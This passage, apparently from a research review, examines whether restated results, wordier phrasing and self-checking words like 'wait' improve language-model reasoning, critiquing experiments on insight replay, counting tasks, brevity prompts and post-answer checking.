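These results don't rule out a benefit from restating the question at the start, because the researchers intervened only after the model had worked through the problem once. They do suggest a risk in the cue that Hao and colleagues used. The cue helped some failed traces reach the right answer, but if a trace has already reached it, rereading the question may only prompt more checking. The researchers also removed only the original question. In the trace that Dang and colleagues print for counting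 the letter "r" in "strawberry", the model begins by restating the task in its own words, and a restatement like that would remain after the prompt was removed.

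## Do restated intermediate results serve as working memory?

Reasoning models also repeat results they have worked out themselves. In the pencil trace, "So 30 pencils are left" comes straight after the equation that produced the 30. A reader gains nothing from the second 30, but it might help the model if it is easier to use than the first.

### What writing a value down does

When a model writes a number down, it settles the value and feeds it back in at the first layer, where later steps can build on it. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether later steps use the written values. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. On multiplication, removing all the words from the training chains and leaving only numbers and symbols did not reduce accuracy.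 They also changed single numbers in the chains. In 8493 × 7, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the model arrived at 59,471 instead of 59,451, which is what a carry of 4 should produce.

However, the model sometimes did not use what it had written. When a digit of the multiplier was 1, it tended to copy the other number from the question, whatever digits appeared in its working. A written value can also save work without being strictly necessary. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on) but writes down only every second one. A model could similarly skip every second arrangement in the cup problem.

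In all these cases, the model writes a value for the first time. The benefit of a second copy is less obvious, because later positions can already attend to the first one. Suppose the shop also has to price its bags of pencils. Early in the trace, the model finds that each bag holds 6 pencils. It then writes 3,000 tokens about discounts, delivery and tax before concluding that a pencil costs 35 cents.

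| | Text just before the price | What the next forward pass has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Without a restatement | One pencil costs 35 cents, so a bag costs | Recognise that it needs the number of pencils in a bag, find the 6 among all the earlier numbers, and multiply it by 35 |
| With a restatement | One pencil costs 35 cents. Each bag holds 6 pencils, so a bag costs | Multiply 6 by 35 |

The model still has to look up the 6 to restate it, but the restatement gives the lookup its own forward pass, and the next pass starts with the result. This can add serial depth even though the 6 already appeared earlier, because the network had to do some work to choose it over 4, 5, 12 or 30. The new copy is also close to where the model needs it. A repetition penalty would make this second 6 less likely.

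A large model can probably look up the 6 and multiply it in a single pass. The restatement should matter more when the calculation is harder or when the trace contains many similar numbers. Restating can also introduce an error. If the model writes 5, the number of bags, it will probably go on to multiply 5 by 35.

### Counting by copying out the items

The clearest evidence that copied text can hold information the model needs comes from counting tasks. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scattered up to 20 short records about cities through long passages and asked models how many there were. When 12 models answered without reasoning first, their median accuracy on 1,000-token passages fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Reasoning raised average accuracy across all record counts and passages of up to 20,000 tokens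 by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

When the models reasoned, they listed the records one by one. Each item repeated something in the prompt, but the running count was much easier to read from the list. The researchers applied a simple classifier to Qwen3-8B's hidden states to predict each record's place in the sequence, from 1 to 10. It was right 46% of the time at the records in the prompt and 98% at the items in the list. This comparison favours the list because it used only traces with numbered items, so the classifier may have partly detected the written numbers.

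The researchers then kept the list fixed and erased hidden states before the model gave its total. Erasing the states at the original records left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen3-8B and 70% for Gemma 4 E4B, so the models no longer needed those records by that point. Erasing the states at the list reduced accuracy to 1% and 15%, respectively.

In another experiment, which used lists without numbers, the researchers copied the hidden states of one item onto the item before it, to see whether the model would act as if it were one place further along. Qwen skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when the item's states were replaced with its own. In nearly all the trials where a model skipped a record, it then continued from the new place. The copied states also contained the content of the later record, so the model may have looked for whatever followed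 that record in the passage without keeping a count. In either case, the restated item determined what the model did next.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, gave seven models one letter per message and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. A model could solve this by updating a running difference between the two counts after each letter. When the models answered directly, the probabilities they gave to the correct answer scored worse on average than an uninformed guess, except in the two conditions with the largest relative difference between the counts. These answers depended mainly on the last few letters. When the models reasoned first, letters at every position influenced the answer nearly equally, although the answer position still attended mostly to the first and last letters of the original sequence.

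The reasoning traces suggest how this happened. The model went through the letters again and wrote down counts, and the answer position attended to those counts. Xue and colleagues chose only a few traces to illustrate this, but report that most of the others they inspected looked similar. The reasoning got much longer as the number of letters increased, and its length depended much less on how close the two counts were. The models seem to have needed the extra text to count letters they hadn't counted while reading.

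### Do earlier results become harder to reach?

In both counting studies, the model copied information from its input. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (Lei, Ding et al., 2026) argues that models should also repeat their own conclusions, because they lose access to earlier ones as the trace grows.

Researchers collected traces from Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B on 60 AIME problems, and a larger model picked out five to seven important conclusions in each trace. The researchers then inserted blank lines between each conclusion and the answer, increasing the distance by up to 40%, and measured how strongly the answer position matched the conclusion in the last layer that attends to the whole text. At the largest distance, the match score was 19.2% lower in Qwen and 3.3% lower in Gemma.

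These percentages describe changes in the raw match scores between query and key, before the network turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%. The shares depend on differences between scores, so the same percentage fall can have very different effects. A 19% fall from 1 to 0.81 reduces a token's weight by 17% relative to a token whose score stays the same, while a 19% fall from 10 to 8.1 reduces it by 85%. The direction of the change was consistent, but the experiment doesn't show how much information the models lost or whether they made more mistakes as a result.

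Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, compared correct and incorrect traces for the same problems. They estimated how much each step depended on earlier ones by combining attention weights with how much small changes in those weights affected the model's predictions. In incorrect traces, the lower layers relied mainly on the current step and its neighbours. In the upper layers, the final summary relied mostly on itself and the last few steps. This weak dependence on early steps may have caused the errors, but early steps may also become less useful once a trace has gone wrong.

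The researchers therefore tried to strengthen the links while the model was writing. In the lower layers, they set a minimum share of attention for earlier context, such as the question. In the upper layers, they carried an average of the previous step's attention values into the start of the next. On AIME 2025, this raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation from 54.9% to 66.7%. Across the 2024 and 2025 competitions, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 70.6%, compared with 65.0% when using the same extra computation for longer reasoning.

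Xu and colleagues also classified 60 problems that the models solved only with the intervention. The original error was a forgotten premise in 38% of them and a slip in carrying an arithmetic result forward in 34%. This fits the idea that models fail to use results they already have. But neither part of the intervention directly retrieves a number from thousands of tokens earlier. The upper-layer change carries over only the step immediately before, and the lower-layer change mainly protects the question during the reasoning. Xu and colleagues call the causal link suggestive.

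### Insight Replay

#### Seven versions of the same trace

To test whether repeating conclusions helps, Lei and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve the 60 AIME problems and then extract five to seven "insights" from each trace. They measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer when different combinations of text came before it.

| Text before the answer | Tokens | Probability of the correct answer |
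|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 16,731 | 0.512 |
| Full trace, then insights | 16,967 | 0.545 |
| Full trace, then question and insights | 17,109 | 0.557 |
| Insights only | 236 | 0.387 |
| Question, then insights | 378 | 0.273 |
| Random tokens, then insights | 16,967 | 0.127 |
| Random tokens, then question and insights | 17,109 | 0.131 |

The insights alone kept 75.6% of the full trace's answer probability with 1.4% of its tokens. But the instructions for extracting them didn't exclude the final answer, so many of the lists may have contained it. The model would then only have needed to copy the answer, as it can from a finished chain of thought.

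Adding the insights to the full trace comes closer to testing restatement, since everything in them should already be in the trace. This raised the probability by 0.033. The researchers didn't add neutral text of the same length after the real trace, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the insights' content from the effect of ending with a tidy list.

Earlier text can interfere with a result even when the result comes directly before the answer. The insights were in that position with or without the random tokens, but placing the random tokens before them lowered the probability from 0.387 to 0.127.

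#### The accuracy model

Lei and colleagues also use a simple model to explain why replay might allow longer reasoning. Suppose a solution has N steps, and each is correct with probability p(N) if the earlier results are fully accessible. They write this as

p(N) = (1 − σ)(1 − T/(NM)),

where T is the difficulty of the task, M is the ability of the model, and σ is the chance of choosing the wrong next sub-question. Dividing a task into more steps makes each one easier, but there are then more steps to get right.

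Their addition is a factor Φ(i), which starts at 1 and falls towards zero as earlier results get further away. The overall accuracy is then

A(N) = p(N)ᴺ × Φ(1) × Φ(2) × … × Φ(N).

Replay keeps the results at a fixed small distance d, so the accuracy becomes [p(N) × Φ(d)]ᴺ. Suppose Φ falls by 0.1% with each step of distance. Without replay, the Φ factors multiply to 0.81 over 20 steps and to less than 0.01 over 100 steps. If replay keeps the results half a step away, they multiply to 0.99 and 0.95. Replay therefore increases both the best length and the highest achievable accuracy.

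Both conclusions follow almost directly from the model's assumptions that old results eventually become inaccessible, that replay happens at every step, and that replay uses no resources and introduces no mistakes. The attention measurements don't show how fast Φ falls in a real model, and it might not fall enough to matter.

#### How much replay helps

In the main experiments, replay happened after the model had finished reasoning. The software prompted the model to list its main conclusions, then inserted the list at the end of the reasoning, along with the question, the current answer and an instruction to verify each conclusion. The model then continued. In a control condition, the software added an instruction to double-check the work but didn't repeat anything. The table gives averages over six open models and four benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

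| Condition | Gain in accuracy over ordinary reasoning | Tokens compared with ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Double-checking only | +0.61 points | 1.12× |
| One replay | +0.90 points | 1.14× |
| Three replays | +1.65 points | 1.36× |

Three replays raised accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is less impressive. Replay gained 1.65 points over ordinary reasoning and 1.04 over double-checking, and the second comparison sets three rounds of replay against one of double-checking. With one round each and almost the same number of tokens, replay led by only 0.29 points. Some of that lead could come from repeating the question or from the more specific prompt to verify, rather than from the repeated conclusions.

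The largest gain was 9.2 points, for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation on programming problems. Without that result, the average gain would be about 1.3 points. Lei and colleagues attribute the smallest gains to starting scores that were already close to the maximum, but that can't explain all of them. The 7-billion-parameter distillation started at 28.3% on the HMMT mathematics competition and gained only 0.7 points.

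The timing also limits what the experiment can show about working memory. The model saw the list only after reaching an answer, so replay could help it check its work but couldn't supply a value when the model first needed it. In the pencil example, this would be like listing "6 pencils in each bag" after the model had priced the bag.

The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Whenever the model finished an attempt, they added a prompt telling it to restate its conclusions. Its average accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed between 25% and 29% from step 200 onwards, while an ordinary training run peaked at 27.9% and later fell to 21.6%. They report only one run of each kind, and the prompt also told the model to check its answer by a different method.

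### An exact reminder compared with neutral text

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested restating a result just before it is used, with a control of equal length. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, processed ledger records one at a time and began each reply with the number of records so far. Without irrelevant text between records, it made no counting errors in 8,000 replies. When a block of irrelevant text came before every record, it lost count in all 20 runs of 400 records.

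In a follow-up with runs of 200 records, Serval added either an exact reminder of the last count or a neutral line with the same number of tokens.

| Text before each record | Runs with a counting error | Replies with the wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral line | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block and exact reminder | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The model made no counting errors in the runs with reminders, so each reminder only repeated the number in the model's previous reply. The reminders were strictly redundant, but the errors disappeared when they were included, and extra token positions can't explain why. The irrelevant block after the previous count was only about 800 tokens long, so even over a fairly short distance, a value may need restating because of what lies between it and the point where it is used.

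The wording could account for some of the difference, though. The reminder labeled the number the "last valid counter", which indicated where to continue from, while the neutral line said that there was no tracking information. The experiment also covers only one small model and a very simple kind of memory.

The reminder was much less reliable when Serval gave it only once, just after the model's first mistake. The context then contained both the correct number and the wrong one the model had just written, which could interfere with it. Of the 15 runs with a mistake, four recovered and stayed correct, four recovered for at least five replies and later failed again, one recovered only briefly, and five never recovered. The last run ended too soon to tell.

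### Copying errors forward

Serval's reminders came from software that knew the true count. A model that restates its own results can also restate its mistakes. To test this, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier replies. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high about 20 records later. When correct reminders preceded every later record, the model returned to the true count within two replies.

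Restating a wrong result can also expose the error. Lei and colleagues describe an AIME problem in which Gemma 4 E4B calculated 128 − 16 − 4 + 1 as 105 instead of 109, and so gave the wrong answer, 233. The list of conclusions repeated the 105, but when the model went through the list, it redid the subtraction, found the mistake and corrected its answer to 237.

The difference probably comes from what each model did with the repeated value. Gemma was reasoning under a prompt to verify each conclusion, while Serval's model was answering directly and only had to add one to the value. Restating a value keeps it available whether it is right or wrong, and the model has to recompute it to check it.

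### Keeping the results and removing the rest

If the results are what matters, a system could keep them and remove the surrounding text. *LightThinker++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to summarise each completed step, hide the original and reopen it when necessary. In one setting, this reduced the peak number of tokens in the context by 69.9% with no loss of accuracy. In another, it reduced the peak by 45% and raised accuracy by 2.42 points. The method saves memory, but the model still has to write each step before hiding it, and has to write the summary as well.

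Summaries can also lose details that matter later. The researchers' earlier system, LightThinker, compressed each step into a few special tokens and couldn't return to the original text. On one grade-school problem, the model needed the numbers 8,000, 4,000 and 24,000, but seems to have kept only the last two. It reached the correct answer while reasoning but gave a wrong one in its final solution. This is a reason to keep the full steps available when nobody can know in advance which details the model will need.

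Lei and colleagues tried a similar approach with an agent that fixes software bugs. After each stage, the agent wrote down what it had found, and these findings replaced the growing history. The agent fixed the bug in 29.75% of attempts, compared with 23.12% when it kept the whole history. But each attempt ended if the prompt approached 40,960 tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from having room for more steps.

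Another option is to store exact values outside the text. In *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026) trained small transformers to write results to an external table and read them back. Their main task was the knapsack problem, in which the model chooses the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A recursive solution often needs the result of the same subproblem several times. With eight items, a model that removed finished working from its context was right 92.6% of the time, and adding the external table raised this to 95.6%. An ordinary chain of thought reached only 5.6%, mostly because the researchers cut off traces that didn't fit into the 512-token context.

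They isolated the effect of the table by training models on the same traces with the table switched off, so the models had to predict each value they would otherwise have read. With ten items, accuracy was 63.8% without the table and 91.8% with it. Exact retrieval helped, but values still had to be restated. Each time the model reads from the table, the software puts the value back into the text, where the next step can use it. On a shortest-path problem with no repeated subproblems, these extra reads and writes made the model take about three times as long, with little or no gain in accuracy.

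## Does wordier text help when the reasoning is the same?

Wordy phrasing differs from restating a value. The padded sentence in the pencil trace contains the same calculation as the bare equation, 48 − 18 = 30, but in more words. To test whether the extra words help, researchers need long and short texts with the same reasoning, which are hard to obtain.

### How difficulty distorts the comparison

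Models write more on problems that are hard for them. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) found that GPT-4o wrote longer answers to problems it couldn't solve without a chain of thought, even under prompts that set a word limit. Long chains will therefore be wrong more often overall, even if their length does no harm. Length can also look more useful than it is. If a model guesses after one line on some attempts and works the problem through on others, the longer attempts will do better because they contain more reasoning.

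Comparing several attempts at the same question removes the differences between questions. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that shorter attempts were still right more often, especially on harder mathematics. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that, on questions a model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest when an attempt was about as long as a typical correct one, or slightly shorter, and fell when attempts were longer or shorter than that. Length made little difference on the easiest and hardest questions.

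Even attempts at the same question can differ in more than wording, because a model that takes a wrong turn may write a lot while trying to recover. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) measured a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy in Qwen3-4B's reasoning. The correlation disappeared when they compared only attempts that followed the same plan. Researchers also cannot correct for difficulty by using length as a proxy. According to *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), many questions prompt long traces even though several models can solve them with little or no written reasoning.

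### Longer steps in worked examples

An influential early experiment seemed to show that length itself helps. In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) lengthened the worked examples in a prompt without adding new facts about the problems. They used GPT-4 to add up to five kinds of step: explaining a key word, rereading the question, summarising the current state, checking the answer and writing an equation. They then tested GPT-3.5 on new problems with these examples in its prompt.

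The longer versions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 65.8% to 78.8% with automatically generated examples and from 64.7% to 70.1% with handwritten ones. Accuracy fell slightly on some tasks, such as joining the last letters of several words, where it went from 73.5% to 71.2% with automatically generated examples. When the researchers shortened the examples by merging neighbouring sentences, accuracy fell to about what the model achieved with no examples.

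This design can't isolate the effect of verbosity, because the examples also change what the model writes when it solves the new problem. A model that has just read several solutions ending with a check will probably check its own answer, and an equation may organise a calculation as well as lengthen it. Jin and colleagues also reported results for the number of steps that worked best on each dataset, which exaggerates the benefit. In another prompt, they told the model that it "must think more steps", which raised GSM8K accuracy from 64.1% to 76.1%. But this was an instruction to do more reasoning, which the model could follow without using more words per step.

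They also put a mistake in each example, found that this did little harm on arithmetic, and concluded that a chain's length matters more than its correctness. But in the arithmetic example they print, the wrong line "10 + 8 = 48" comes just before the correct "10 + 38 = 48", so the example still demonstrates the right method.

### Short and long attempts with the same plan

In the first part of their study, Wang and Reid sampled many answers from each of 25 models and used them without rewriting. They paired a short answer to a question with one from the same model that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long.

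A Qwen model read the answers with their numbers hidden and judged whether their plans matched. On GSM8K, a program first checked that both answers used the same arithmetic operations, with the same dependencies between them. This check doesn't work on the more symbolic problems in MATH-500, so the Qwen model judged those alone. Claude Opus 4.8 then repeated the judging on 6,065 MATH-500 pairs, including every pair in which only one answer was right.

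The table shows how much more accurate the longer answers were on MATH-500, in percentage points.

| Models | Pairs chosen by the Qwen judge | Pairs chosen by the Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillations | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −2.4 |

For most reasoning models, a longer version of the same plan was no better. The DeepSeek distillations were an exception, and nobody knows why. Models that other developers trained from the same starting point, on text from the same teacher, gained nothing. For models without reasoning training, the result depends on the judge. With the Qwen judge, the difference could easily be chance, but with the Claude judge, the longer answers were probably slightly worse.

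The GSM8K comparison covered only about 13 models, and some weaker ones did better with longer answers. Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points, while Qwen3-0.6B with its reasoning switched off and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation each gained 4.6.

#### What the extra text contained

A labelling model then classified the extra text in each longer answer without being shown which answer was right. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when the longer answer was right than when it was wrong, in any group of models. Checking was more common when the longer answer was right, both in the DeepSeek distillations and in the other reasoning models. A second labelling model gave the same result, and two word-frequency analyses were consistent with it.

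So the pairs had the same plan but not always the same content, since the longer answer might include a check that the shorter one lacked. Where longer answers did better, these checks may be the reason. The finding on elaboration is a little weaker than it sounds, because the researchers recorded only whether each kind of text was present, not how much there was. If nearly every longer answer contained some elaboration, its presence couldn't distinguish wins from losses even if the amount mattered.

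The design also misses any benefit wordier text has by helping a model choose a better plan. Suppose restating the question makes a model more likely to subtract the 18 pencils before dividing. Attempts that divide first have a different plan, so the comparison excludes them and misses this benefit. The near-zero differences therefore measure only the effect of wordiness among attempts with the same plan.

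### Rewriting a trace with the calculation held fixed

In the second part of the study, Wang and Reid rewrote traces to control their content more closely. They represented each arithmetic trace as a graph, with a node for every calculation and an arrow wherever one calculation uses the result of another. The pencil trace has three nodes in a line: 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 18 = 30 and 30 ÷ 5 = 6. Two traces match if they have the same calculations, values and arrows, as the padded sentence and the bare equation do.

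Four models solved problems from eight benchmarks. Either the same model or Qwen3-32B then rewrote each trace into a concise version and a wordy one. The researchers hid the numbers in each version, put the text after the question, and asked the model to complete "The answer is".

#### The two validators

In practice, the researchers didn't require an exact graph match. One validator was a small statistical model that combined several features of the graph and the text, including the relative length of the rewrite. The researchers trained it on Claude's judgements of which rewrites were equivalent, and it worked only on arithmetic and algebra. The other was the Qwen judge, which could assess rewrites from every benchmark.

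| Model | Gain from wordy text on GSM8K, statistical validator | Same, Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | +6.9 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +5.3 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +2.1 | −1.9 |

The validators gave different results because they kept different rewrites. The statistical validator accepted 28.8% of Qwen3-32B's concise GSM8K rewrites but only 12.9% of its wordy ones. The Qwen judge accepted wordy rewrites more often than concise ones. When the researchers kept only rewrites that both validators accepted, the typical effect shrank by about half.

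The Qwen judge is also not very reliable. It agreed with Claude Sonnet on 88.3% of GSM8K rewrites, but both accepted most rewrites, so they would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Wang and Reid report typical gains of 1 to 4 points under the Qwen judge, and a gain under at least one validator in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. But about 21 would pass by chance if gains and losses were equally likely and the validators were independent, because 20 of the combinations had two chances to pass. Some effects outside arithmetic were much larger than the typical gain. On a task of tracking coin flips, wordy text raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 16.4 points and lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's by 20.6.

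#### Hidden numbers

When the researchers hid the numbers more thoroughly, the benefit of wordy text grew, typically to about triple its original size. On one set of arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B's gain rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points. They take this as evidence that the model uses the structure of the prose and doesn't just copy numbers from it.

The pencil example suggests a simpler explanation for the threefold increase, which is that hiding the numbers left the padded version with more information than the concise one. The concise step becomes "? − ? = ?", while the padded sentence still shows that the pencils sold are subtracted from the pencils the shop began with. Those words matter much less when the model can see its own numbers, so the threefold increase overstates what they contribute in normal use. The main experiment also hid numbers, and some of its smaller gains could have the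 same cause.

#### Filler of similar length

A separate experiment left the numbers visible. Qwen3-32B rewrote correct GSM8K solutions at several levels of detail, and the researchers cut each one off before the last step. Six models then had to give the answer. As a control, the researchers padded the shortest version, which averaged 19 words, with fluent text unrelated to the problem. They intended to match the longest version, at 285 words, but the padded text averaged only about 119, so the fairest comparison is with an intermediate version of about 139 words.

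Padding changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points compared with the shortest version. The intermediate version beat the padded one in all six models, by 2 to 25 points. Wang and Reid conclude that filler recovers none of the benefit, which is nearly right. The exception is Mistral-7B, which gained 4.9 points from padding and another 24.7 from relevant detail. It gained 33 points between the shortest and longest versions, starting from 48%. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained only 2, but it started at 97% and had almost no room to improve.

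Whether a detail is redundant seems to depend on which model reads it. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren et al., 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's compact reasoning omits familiar facts and elementary steps. Strong models could use this reasoning almost without loss, but weaker ones benefited only partly.

Another weakness of all the rewriting experiments is that the model reads text it would not have written. In a pilot, Wang and Reid used a procedure that accepts or rejects supplied tokens according to how likely the model is to produce them. The procedure rejected the first token of all 335 wordy rewrites. Three of the four models tested in the main rewriting experiment were also from the Qwen family, as were the judge and the shared rewriter. Replacing the judge with a model from another family did not change the direction of the non-arithmetic results, but the range of test models is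 still narrow.

### Asking models to be brief

Prompting a model to be brief avoids the problem of unfamiliar text, because the model still writes the text itself. Lee and colleagues tried 31 prompts on three sets of mathematics problems. The prompts included "be concise", limits on words or steps, and instructions to ignore grammar or write only numbers and equations. The table gives accuracy and average output length on the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

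| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 81%, 586 tokens | 81%, 324 tokens | 74%, 552 tokens |
| Be concise | 80%, 415 tokens | 78%, 227 tokens | 77%, 443 tokens |
| Ignore grammar | 79%, 189 tokens | 77%, 173 tokens | 68%, 217 tokens |
| Only numbers or equations | 79%, 222 tokens | 77%, 130 tokens | 63%, 304 tokens |
| Only the final answer | 42%, 10 tokens | 48%, 8 tokens | 43%, 20 tokens |

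GPT-4o lost only about two points when it dropped about two thirds of its text. Llama lost 11 points when it could write only numbers and equations, although it still used 304 tokens. This suggests that ordinary words helped Llama in a way that they didn't help the other two models. All three models are from 2024 and wrote far less than current reasoning models do.

#### Does each problem need a minimum number of tokens?

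When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against output length, most of the prompts fell near a single curve. They propose that, for a given model, each question has a "token complexity" τ, and that the model answers correctly if its output has at least τ tokens and incorrectly if it has fewer, whatever style it writes in. For one competition problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens, and 29 of the 31 prompts fitted the rule.

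Across five models and three datasets, the best threshold for each question correctly sorted 90% to 97% of the answers into right and wrong. But the researchers chose each threshold after seeing the same answers they used to test it. If a model solves a question under every prompt, any low enough threshold fits perfectly. That may partly explain why the rule worked best on GSM8K, where most answers were right. A stronger test would use some prompts to set the threshold, then use that threshold to predict the results of other prompts.

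Length alone also doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. GPT-4o got 75.0% right with 185 tokens of bullet points and 78.8% with 189 tokens of ungrammatical prose. When told to abbreviate its words, it used 275 tokens and got only 74.2% right.

A minimum number of steps could produce much the same pattern. If a model has to write three equations to solve the pencil problem, it will fail under any limit that leaves room for only one, however it words that equation. Its success would then depend on length even though the wording had no effect. Tomlinson and colleagues proved lower bounds on how a chain must grow as the input does, whereas token complexity is an estimate for a particular model. On GSM8K, it averaged 42 tokens for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 18 for Sonnet.

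If the hypothesis were exactly true, GPT-4o could match its best accuracy on MATH-500 with an average of 172 tokens, compared with 635 when thinking step by step and 505 when asked to be concise. This would require knowing each question's threshold in advance. In one method, the model first estimates a token budget. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that this cut the text by about two thirds on mathematics tasks with a small loss of accuracy. But when Lee and colleagues tried the prompt-only version on GPT-4o, it was slightly less accurate than telling the model to ignore grammar, and used more tokens. The survey also describes Chain of Draft, in which the model is told to write only a few words per step and can use as little as 7.6% of the usual text.

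#### Can brevity make a model more accurate?

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that asking large models for short answers raised their accuracy by 26 points. But the experiment used only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones. As with the failed traces that Hao and colleagues used, this selection left fewer correct answers that could become wrong. Running the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems would have shown whether it also caused new errors. Even on the selected problems, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models in reading comprehension.

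#### Recent models and coding agents

Tests on newer models mostly concern coding agents. A popular prompt called Caveman tells an agent to write in clipped phrases but leave code and commands unchanged. JetBrains' *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026) tested it on Claude Sonnet 5 over 82 tasks and found that it cut output by 8.5%. The terse agent scored higher on 8 tasks, lower on 10 and the same on 64. The saving was small because little of the output was prose. The test used a low reasoning setting, so it provides little evidence about long chains of thought.

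The blog post *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 14% fewer tokens with a terse prompt and solved 83 of 92 tasks, compared with 86 without it. The three-task difference could be chance. On about a third of the tasks, the terse prompt made the output longer.

The effect of asking for brevity also depends on how much a model normally writes. *Agent Capsules* (2026) added a target of 300 to 400 words to the prompts of agents that work together on tasks such as code review. This cut the output of verbose models by 74% to 86%, but lowered the quality of work from models whose output was already short. The researchers therefore made their system ask for brevity only when a group of agents averaged more than 1,500 tokens each.

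## Do "wait" and repeated checking earn their length?

In Wang and Reid's pairs of answers with the same plan, checking was the only kind of extra text that was more common when the longer answer was right. The check in the pencil trace begins with "Wait", a marker word like "but", "hmm" and "alternatively". A marker word signals a second look or a change of direction but does no calculation. The check after it may find a mistake or repeat sums that were already right. A model can also write a marker word without checking, or check without writing one.

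### What the word indicates

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) counted "wait" in the output of 120 models and checkpoints and found that models mostly pick up the word from training text that contains reasoning traces, although people often take it as a sign that reinforcement learning has taught a model to reflect. In 18 reinforcement learning runs on models that didn't already use the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points. In 17 of those runs, "wait" still appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens, and no other opener such as "hmm" or "let me check" took its place. Large gains therefore don't require the word, but these models may have checked their work in plainer language.

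"Wait" is somewhat more informative than filler, because a model writes it more often after an error. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3, an open model, partial solutions that were either correct or contained one wrong sum. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of the cases with an error and 25.4% of those without. If one step in twenty were wrong and these rates held throughout a trace, about 87% of its "waits" would follow correct steps.

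*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much information each hidden state in a trace carried about the correct solution. The estimate jumped at no more than 5% of positions, and the tokens there were often "So", "Hmm" or "Wait". But the estimate used the state that produces the word, so the information was there before the word entered the text. The traces also averaged only about 500 tokens, so the analysis provides little evidence about checks late in a long trace.

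Marker words are also more common in traces that end in a wrong answer. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, found that a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation gave "Wait" an average probability of 15.4% at the start of a paragraph in correct traces and 25.8% in incorrect ones. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports more unproductive self-reflection in incorrect traces than in correct ones of similar length. A model may reconsider more often when it is already having trouble with a problem, so these results don't show that the word does harm.

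Hwang and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct answer through each trace and found that it often jumps. Before the jump, the model tends to use "wait" to explore an alternative, and afterward to recheck a decision it has already made. In a trace printed in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), two early "waits" help a small Qwen model correct its reading of the problem, but the ninth and twelfth don't help.

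### Checking after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often a model's later checks change its answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another language model to find every point where a trace reached a possible answer. Over 90% of the passages between consecutive answers left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

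Nobody knows in advance which checks will find a mistake. Kang and colleagues stopped the reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared. This used 24.5% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points, a loss comparable to the gain from all the checking.

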